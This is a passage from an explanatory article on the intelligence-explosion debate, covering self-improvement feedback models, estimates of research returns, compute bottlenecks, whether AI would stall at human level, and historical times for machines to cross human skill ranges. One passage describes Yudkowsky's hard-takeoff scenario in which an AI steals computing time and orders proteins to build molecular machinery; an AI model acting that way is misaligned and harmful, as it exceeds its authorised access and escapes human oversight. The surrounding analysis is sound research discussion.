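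1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + *k*<sup>3</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

If each improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more, the AI makes as many improvements as its programmers, and at 0.9 it makes nine for each one of theirs. In both cases progress dies out if the programmers stop, so an AI could make most of the improvements to itself and still be unable to continue alone. A small increase near the threshold of 1 has a large effect, since going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total number of improvements by ten.

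In these terms, Eurisko and the other programs whose stalling led to the charge of a "bootstrap fallacy" had a *k* below 1. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", but he thought bootstrapping from an intelligent core might achieve powerful results.

### Diminishing returns

There is no reason for *k* to stay constant. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson argued that people try the biggest and easiest improvements first, which cancels out much of the benefit of becoming smarter. He added that big, easy improvements are rare and that most growth comes from many small ones spread across the whole economy. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long stream of easy improvements when nobody else had. He and Yudkowsky debated the question again at length on their shared blog in 2008. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made diminishing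 returns a central part of his case against an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky replied that human progress was a poor guide because people had not been redesigning their own brains. He also thought history was less smooth than Hanson suggested, with long periods of little change interrupted by leaps such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons. He described AI research as a few big successes among many failures. His point about brains weakens Hanson's comparison, but it gives no positive reason to think that an AI would keep finding easy improvements.

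In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on investment. If an AI spends its mental work on getting better hardware or algorithms, how much more mental work can it then do? He described three possible answers.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems take exponentially more work for each further step of progress. Suppose that *w* units of work yield log *w* in base 10, so 1,000 units yield 3. If the AI adds those 3 to its next effort, it gets log 1,003, or about 3.001, so reinvesting gains it almost nothing. In this scenario, even millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single one.

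If *k* is just above 1, AI speeds up growth without any one AI pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that an economy with such machines would take between a month and a year to double in size. As evidence for this view, the world economy has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, even though people constantly reinvest their gains. That steady growth also counts against the 1998 argument that feedback must produce either a snap or a halt.

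If *k* is well above 1, the result is an "intelligence explosion". People have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. Yudkowsky added that intelligence had not become exponentially harder to improve, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also about improving brains by mutation, and algorithms might be easier or harder to improve.

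### The growth equation

Recent work on the question mostly uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply it to AI software. With slightly different symbols, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*<sup>*a*</sup> *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup>.

Here *R* is the amount of research effort, *c* is a constant, and *A* is the quality of the software, measured for example by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

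While people do the research, better software does not produce more researchers. But if AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c*′ *A*<sup>1+*a*−*b*</sup>,

where *c*′ is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>*a*−*b*</sup>. If *a* is greater than *b*, growth keeps accelerating. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if *a* is smaller, growth slows down.

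The ratio *a*/*b* therefore has a threshold at 1, as *k* does. But a chain of improvements ends if *k* is below 1, while software with *a*/*b* below 1 keeps improving, at a percentage rate that falls over time.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two outcomes with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. When they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The table extends the example to a fourth doubling.

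| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, which outpaces the growth of the workforce. In the explosion, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many, so it takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two months, the times add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. Real software would reach physical limits first, though nobody knows how far away those are.

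Software can still improve quickly during a fizzle. If the first doubling takes a month and *a*/*b* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, but the software becomes about 30 times as good in roughly ten months.

### What the estimates show

Researchers can estimate *a*/*b* from past growth rates. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio *a*/*b* then equals the software's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

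*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several published estimates with a new one based on the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of performance.

| Field | Central estimate of *a*/*b* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

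Most of the ranges include 1, so they allow either outcome. The highest estimate, for language models, comes from Ho and Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. They pointed out that this count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models depend on a technique that came largely from computer vision. They also noted that Jones's equation was meant for economies that grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

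Tadepalli added a second condition for the period when people still do part of the research. Besides becoming cheaper to run, AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up the research. It still has to become cheaper because the same chips have to do more work as it takes over more tasks.

The central estimates met both conditions, but only barely met the one for running costs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain figures. Tadepalli cautioned that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depended mostly on how fast AI was becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

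### Chips and experiments

Setting *R* proportional to *A* assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research effort at AI companies. If the number of chips stays fixed, extra AI researchers can increase only the other third, which means dividing *a*/*b* by three. Even their estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

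That calculation assumes extra researchers can always partly make up for missing experiments. If they can do so only up to a point, progress has a maximum speed. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson gives one version of the standard formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30 times, which would still fit a year's progress into 12 days.

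Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. In their simpler analysis, each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a 2.6 percent rise in computing power per employee. Any figure above 1 means enough AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

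However, companies may need to test ideas on models almost as large as their best ones, and those models had grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these large experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its computing power, their estimate fell to about zero. At that value, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

The data are too weak to settle which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed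 much, the result of about zero could be badly wrong.

Forethought responds to the objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps when an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of ability, but not if every experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest model the chips can train, because each one then uses as much of the hardware as before.

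Many past improvements in algorithms were also valuable only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else about 2.6. If this pattern continued, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would lose the main source of past gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found such algorithms because they expected to have ever more computing power. If so, researchers who didn't expect more might find other kinds.

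They also roughly calculated whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and took *a*/*b* to be about 1. At that value, research has to become twice as productive each time algorithms become twice as efficient to sustain the feedback. They estimated that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

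Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Compounded over the 16 points, that is an average gain of about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent would have required staff to be about nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues thought even the fourfold estimate was probably too high. However, the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

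### What would make a takeoff hard

A *k* above 1 is not enough for a hard takeoff, because each round of improvement might take years. In 2013, Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing further fissions. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

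The reaction grew this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half.

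AI improvements also take very different amounts of time. Editing a program can take minutes, training a new model can take months, and building a chip factory takes years. In Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", *k* is well above 1 for the quick improvements alone. The AI would rewrite its software and buy or steal time on existing computers. By the time these gains ran out, it would be intelligent enough to design molecular machinery and order the proteins for it from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours.

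The dispute over chips therefore matters for both whether a takeoff happens and how fast it goes. If software can sustain the feedback on existing chips, the takeoff could be very fast. If each round also needs new chips, AI could still pay for its own growth, because better models bring in more money to buy them, but it could grow no faster than the chip supply. Even that supply is growing quickly, by a factor of about 3.3 a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Training runs also take time, but Forethought argues that better algorithms could shorten them, so training time might slow an explosion without preventing one.

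The reactor also shows why Yudkowsky advised designers in *Creating Friendly AI* to prepare early for a hard takeoff, which would leave people little chance to add safeguards once it began. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. His team put in neutron-absorbing rods before adding the 57th layer, then pulled one out a little at a time and watched the instruments. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make the same calculation for an AI. Recent estimates of *a*/*b* are still far too uncertain for that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence for runaway growth in software as inconclusive, but recommends preparing for it anyway.

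## Whether an AI would stay at human level

An AI's chain of improvements could run out at any level of ability, including roughly that of a person. In 1998 Yudkowsky thought an AI might halt there for some years, but by 2002 he considered it implausible that one would stay at that level for long. His opponents have since gained a new argument from language models, which learn from human work and so may level off near human ability.

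### The exchange of September 1998

The dispute began in a debate about Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea because conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. Thirteen people commented, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists.

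Max More, one of the thirteen, had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, which was the step most others questioned. But he doubted that anything drastically more intelligent would follow at once. He granted that engineers could make a human-level AI superhuman in a weak sense by speeding it up, but Vinge himself had observed that a very fast dog still can't play chess. A very fast human mind would still have a human imagination, and it would have to wait for experiments and work with slower people. More also pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not made anyone smarter. He thought that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

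Yudkowsky called the possibility that an AI would stay at human level the best objection anyone had raised, and he conceded a good deal to it. He wrote that all people have pretty much the same level of intelligence, which could be an accident or could mark a "universal bottleneck" where developing minds get stuck. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop.

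The AI he thought might get stuck was human-equivalent only in his weaker sense, in which a computer's speed and accuracy make up for the human abilities it lacks. If it had only a tenth of a brain's computing power available and could not improve on the efficiency its creators had achieved, it might stay at human level through two or three more doublings of power, or three to four and a half years at 18 months per doubling. His upper limit of ten years allows for between six and seven doublings, about a hundredfold increase, from a tenth of a brain's power to ten times a brain's. He did not say how he arrived at ten years, but growth in hardware would explain it, since the computer industry would eventually relieve a shortage of computing power even if the AI contributed nothing.

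In his reply to Yudkowsky the next day, Hanson argued that people were an example of growing intelligence. A six-year-old calls someone smart who knows a lot and can do a lot, and by that standard modern people are vastly smarter than their ancestors of 100,000 years ago. Much of the gain comes from how people organise themselves, but scores on individual intelligence tests have risen too.

Yudkowsky thought people were a poor guide because they had not redesigned their own brains. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected that cultures improve themselves too, since they can choose what adults teach the young. He added that the sharp breaks in human history had been changes in growth rates, not sudden jumps in amounts. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky did not see why their number was relevant. He argued that evolution had made people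 smarter, and smarter people had produced more culture and more people, but they had not made themselves smarter.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly measuring different things. Hanson looked at what intelligence produces, and Yudkowsky at intelligence itself. Both could be right, because an AI could become far more intelligent than any person while the economy grew only slightly faster. Yudkowsky's measure is the right one for judging whether an AI has stayed at human level, though Hanson's is closer to what most people would notice.

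They also disagreed about how many ideas the builders were missing. Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was far from true, and that Lenat himself had concluded after Eurisko that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky responded by writing five of the big insights in about a sentence each. He compared them to general relativity, whose central idea takes two sentences to state and years to understand. He added that Lenat was wrong, because Cyc, the store of common-sense knowledge that Lenat built after Eurisko, had failed in all its major goals.

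An AI that lacks one big idea could pass the human level soon after someone finds it, while an AI that needs a million small ideas will probably pass it slowly. Language models partly support both views. One general training method replaced much hand-built machinery, but it works only because the network learns an enormous number of small facts and regularities.

Yudkowsky ended with the sequence of events he expected, with a line marking where the guesses began. Above the line, the AI breaks through its architectural bottleneck and reaches human intelligence, which can then "be easily enhanced". Below it, a sudden burst of optimization takes the AI very far beyond human intelligence. He was therefore more confident that an AI would surpass the human level than about how far it would go. The next day Hanson told him that his analysis rested on unusual assumptions and was so opaque that people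 spent more time trying to understand it than discussing Vinge's.

### From a possible halt to "very little chance"

In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky hoped and roughly estimated that there was "very little chance" of ending up with a merely human-equivalent AI. Evolution did not redesign itself while it produced the human mind, so he saw no reason for an AI's progress to level off where evolution's had. He also expected programming ability, which an AI would apply to itself, to rise sharply near human level, reasoning that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals.

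He called the point about Neanderthals a historical fact, but nobody has observed whether they could program. Even if he was right, it shows only that programming requires something close to human intelligence, not that a mind just past that threshold can improve on its builders' work. If he turned out to be wrong about the transition, his advice was to "grit our teeth", announce the AI publicly and hope for the best.

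Yudkowsky was more categorical in the 2002 paper. He described infrahuman and transhuman AI as "both plausible as self-consistent durable entities" and said human-equivalent AI was not. He called human equivalence a chimera, meaning both a mythical creature and an awkward hybrid.

### The coincidence argument

His reasoning in the paper comes down to four premises.

1. People find themselves at the human level because theirs is the first species intelligent enough to ask about it. This explains why they observe that level, and no limit on intelligence has to lie there.
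2. Programmers working with transistors use different materials and methods from evolution working with neurons, and a mind that rewrites itself is different again. A limit on evolved brains need not apply to AI.
3. An AI can become more capable in several ways, such as better software or more hardware. To hold it at human level, something would have to block all of them at that level.
4. Nothing connects these possible blocks with the level that *Homo sapiens* happens to occupy.

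It would therefore be "too much coincidence" for an AI to reach human level and then stay there for long.

The paper also undermines the 1998 concession. According to its account of evolution, complex adaptations are usually universal within a species, so people would have roughly equal intelligence whether or not their level was a bottleneck. "All the other sentients" are one species with one design, and a single case can't show where minds in general get stuck. There is also little sign that evolution had reached a limit, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for only a short time compared with *Homo erectus*.

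The argument is stronger if the range of human ability is narrow. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to stall at any point on a scale of ability from 0 to 100. If people occupy two points of the scale, the chance of a stall among them is 2 percent. If they occupy 30, it is 30 percent, and a stall there would be no great coincidence. The fourth premise matters even more, because if something does connect an AI's progress with the human level, a stall there could be likely however narrow the range.

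The premises also imply little about speed. An AI might never stop improving and still take 20 years to get from the ability of an average person to that of the best. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to make this quick, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. He admitted that a basic limit at the human level was conceivable, but said there was no evidence for one.

### Vinge and Chalmers

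Vinge's answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as people was "Yes, but only briefly". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, quoted by Elon University, he said it was only a small leap from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones. He was not certain this would happen, however. In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, and ranked second the possibility that people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software, and that no Singularity would occur.

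In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful argument for the step beyond human level. He called a method of producing intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because people can't produce a genius by getting better at it. Copying a brain in software isn't clearly extendible either, because making the copy more accurate only makes it more like the original. Chalmers thought that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were probably extendible. If people build a human-level AI by one of these methods, or by one that soon leads to them, they should soon be able to build a more intelligent one.

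Chalmers mentioned two ways AI might stop at human level. Human intelligence might already be at a limit, or at a local peak from which no easy path leads higher. Or people might be able to create intelligence equal to their own but no greater. He thought neither was very plausible but did not rule them out.

Chalmers's "soon" was also far looser than Yudkowsky's. He defined it as within decades, although he thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable. An AI that stayed at human level for 15 years would exceed Yudkowsky's ten-year limit but still be consistent with Chalmers's argument.

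### A ceiling set by human work

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, which gives it a connection with the human level that a seed AI would not have had. The usual measure of error in this training is the cross-entropy. If *p* stands for the probabilities of the next word in human text and *q* for the model's predictions, the average error is

*H*(*p*, *q*) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*).

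Here *H*(*p*) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the penalty for predictions that differ from what people write. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. A perfectly trained model would therefore write as people write. If it produced a better proof than the one in the text, the training program would count this as an error. As the penalty approaches zero, further training can improve the model's predictions less and less. A model that levelled off near human ability would do so because human work was its target, and the fourth premise of the coincidence argument would be false.

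*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies that developers train models on almost all written text, not on one person's work. A model could make plans using more knowledge than any individual has, carry them out faster, and use specialised programs to search through possibilities as no person can. This is a good reason to expect an imitator to outperform any one person overall. But much of the gain is in breadth and speed, and More had already granted that a fast human-level mind would be superhuman in a weak sense. It is less clear whether breadth also leads to better ideas, though it might, for example if a method that only chemists know could solve a problem in biology.

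Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to pick the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right has to factor each number to predict what comes next, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper copies down an experiment's result, while the model has to predict it. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore take far more than human ability. In practice, though, most of the training data is ordinary prose, and a model can get a very good score without learning to factor anything. The example shows that prediction is not limited to human level in principle, but it doesn't show that training will take a model past that level.

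In practice, developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. In later training, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has a better than 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 500, and training on that success makes the next one more likely. Because nobody has to supply a solution, this works just as well on problems that no person has solved.

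Games provided early evidence that an AI can surpass human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating expert Go players, then improved by playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, refers to a "proof of concept" that human ability is not a meaningful ceiling on some concrete, clearly defined tasks.

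The method needs a quick and reliable check. A game of Go ends with a winner, but it may take ten years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Where there is no quick check, developers often depend on people's ratings, and human ability again limits the model, because raters can't reward an improvement they don't recognise. But people can often recognise better work than they could produce. Many mathematicians, for example, can follow a proof they would never have found. Ratings could therefore take a model some way past its raters, though probably not as far as a check that doesn't depend on human judgement. An imitation ceiling is implausible for mathematics and programming, though less so for taste and judgement.

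### One more researcher among millions

More doubted that a few human-level AIs would make much difference, however fast they were. He argued that the world already has millions of researchers, so another would add almost nothing, even to the effort to improve AI. In a post collected by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan suggested that people already create superhuman intelligences in the form of companies, since no one person is said to understand everything about a Boeing 747. By that standard, an AI could be smarter than any individual and still be less capable than a large firm.

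But developers would have no reason to stop at one AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes millions of copies working together and exchanging information much faster than people can by speaking and writing. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers runs 100,000 copies of an AI as good as any of them. Its research effort is then about 100 times as large. Even if the copies duplicate each other's work, so that progress rises only with the square root of effort, the company advances about ten times as fast. It would gain less if it had too few chips to run all the copies' experiments.

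Even without the copies, the people who brought the AI up to human level would presumably keep working on it. If the AI gave them no help, they could still improve it at the old pace, and it would stay at human level only if they ran out of ideas just as it got there. This also weakens More's comparison with cognitive scientists, who had never built a mind and could not edit the ones they studied. The builders of a human-level AI would have built one and could edit it. More's argument is a good reason to expect the AI to take years instead of days to pass human level, but not to expect progress to stop.

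### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky regarded the differences between people as a "surface froth" on a huge store of shared machinery. He thought people pay too much attention to these differences because they compete over them. The whole human species covers a very small part of a scale that runs from an amoeba upwards.

In particular skills, though, people differ greatly. Under the Elo system for rating chess players, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>) points a game. A casual player might be rated 1,000 and a world champion 2,800. With that 1,800-point gap, the casual player can expect about one point from every 32,000 games, although both players have brains of the same design.

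Both descriptions can be correct, because small differences in brains and large differences in practice together produce very unequal performance. Which description matters for AI depends on how AI improves. Adding one missing part to a design might take a system from below the average person to above the best, but a system that engineers improve gradually could spend a long time between those levels.

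An AI would take longer to cross a wide range of human ability, but the width wouldn't make it stop there. An AI as good at programming as the average person could do nothing useful for AI research, since the average person can't program. The feedback Yudkowsky expected from self-improvement would become strong only when the AI approached the level of skilled researchers, near the top of the range. An AI could therefore take many years to get from the bottom of the range to near the top, and then leave it quickly.

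### The last abilities

AI may still lack some abilities long after it has gained the others. Developers make the fastest progress on abilities for which they have many examples and quick checks, so the last ones will tend to be those that lack both. Research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is plausibly one of them. A single missing ability can also slow all the work that depends on it. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of a project at their usual speed, AI can make the whole project no more than ten times as fast.

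This contradicts the 2002 paper less than it appears to. Yudkowsky never expected an AI to have the same balance of strengths and weaknesses as a human. An AI that lacked some essential ability would count as infrahuman, and he thought infrahuman AI could last. By the time such an AI acquired the missing ability, its other abilities would be well beyond any person's, so it would move quickly from below human level to above it. The difficulty of the last abilities is therefore a reason to expect a plateau just below human level.

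An outside observer might find it hard to tell the difference, because a system that is much better than people at most things and worse at a few could seem about human-level overall for as long as the gaps remain. Such a system also resembles the AI that Yudkowsky thought in 1998 might stall for years, with some human abilities and a computer's strengths to make up for the ones it lacked. He expected growth in computing power to end the stall within ten years. If the system lacks a way to learn judgement, more computing power might not be enough, and there is no particular reason to expect the stall to end within a decade.

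### Positions since 2025

Recent writers who expect AI to surpass people tend to claim less than Yudkowsky did about how quickly it will happen. Google DeepMind's safety plan adopts the "no human ceiling assumption", that AI will not stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. This rules out a permanent plateau but leaves open how long an AI might take to surpass the best people. The company still concludes from it that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety, that people will have to make decisions in relatively short periods, and that they will need ways to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

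*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. That would still be far slower than Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, which would take days or hours. Cunningham and colleagues judged in 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

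On the other side, Thorstad notes that a panel of experts was particularly critical of the intelligence explosion hypothesis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggested in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people already do some tasks nearly as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance.

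The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows how little greater intelligence can improve some forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent will have an average error of 0.21, and one who says 60 percent will have an average error of 0.22. No forecaster, however intelligent, can beat the second one by more than 0.01 on average.

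The 70 percent, however, reflects only what can be known from a certain body of evidence. A forecaster that could read every local newspaper and poll might be able to put the same event at 95 percent, and if that estimate was right, its average error would fall below 0.05. People may be near the limit for the evidence they can take in, but an AI that can take in more has a different limit. Other tasks have no limit anywhere near the human level. There is no known bound on the difficulty of the theorems that can be proved, or on how much an AI's design can be improved.

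## How long machines have stayed in the human range

Machines have gone from ordinary to expert human ability in many individual skills. AI Impacts, a group that researches the history and future of AI progress, has collected examples of how long this took.

| Skill | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest-rated player | 49 |
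| English draughts | About 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | 38 |
| Go | By 1987, beginner | 2017, best player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | 20 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1996, just below eye doctors | 2016, level with eye doctors | 20 |
| Image recognition | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

Some of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956, though it is unclear how well it played. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional at StarCraft, a war game in which both sides move at once. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*,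 notes that AlphaStar compares less well with human players if it is not allowed to give commands faster than a person can.

### Chess and the choice of endpoints

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at 800. The first complete chess program, in 1957, probably played at about that level, although this estimate comes from a graph by Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. In 2006, 49 years later, Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, above the 2,851 of Kasparov, the highest-rated person. If the range ends instead with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, programs took 40 years to cross it, but one short match can't show which player has the higher rating.

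The starting point makes a much bigger difference. Between 1957 and 2006 the best programs gained 2,102 rating points, or about 43 a year. At that pace, a program would take 31 years to get from an average player's 1,500 to Kasparov's rating, 15 years from a professional's 2,200, and three and a half years from 2,700, which only a few dozen players reach. Machines spent either half a century or only a few years in the human range, depending on whether "human level" means any competent player or the very best.

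The ratings show no halt at the top of the human range. The best program's rating rose by 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, slightly faster than before, and reached 3,558. The comparison with people is approximate, because programs are rated mostly on games against other programs. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that Kasparov could have expected about 43 points from 100 games against the Rybka of 2006. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, could have expected about two points at his peak from 100 games against the best program of 2020.

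Estimates for Go vary even more. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, counts more than 30 years from beginner level to AlphaGo's defeat of the top-ranked player in May 2017. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives twenty years from losing to children to beating everyone, but only six months from never having beaten a professional to being world champion.

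### Why image recognition took three years

Where the measure is an error rate, simple arithmetic gives the time in the range. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a Princeton University blog, describes the usual pattern, in which the human error rate stays the same while the machine's falls exponentially and crosses it. If a machine's error halves every *h* years, the time it takes to fall from *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>2</sub> is

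*h* log<sub>2</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sub>2</sub>).

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures on which researchers test image recognition. A program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error was 19 percent. The better of two trained people in an earlier study had an error of 5.1 percent. The best programs' error fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 4.5 percent in 2015, halving about every 1.7 years. The human range, from 19 to 5.1 percent, is 1.9 halvings wide, so at that rate a program would cross it in just over three years. Progress slowed after 2015, but this is hard to interpret because little error was left to remove.

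### Contests and open problems since 2023

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that where AI has overtaken experts since 2023, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65 percent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39 percent. About a year later, the best models outscored the experts. Margondai and colleagues give less weight to results that companies report about their own models, and warn that a model may have seen a test's questions in training.

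The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, avoids the second problem because its questions are new each year. It has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, the standard for a silver medal, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computers needed days. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Google's model worked from the ordinary text within the contestants' time limit. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, the news agency AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved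 One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

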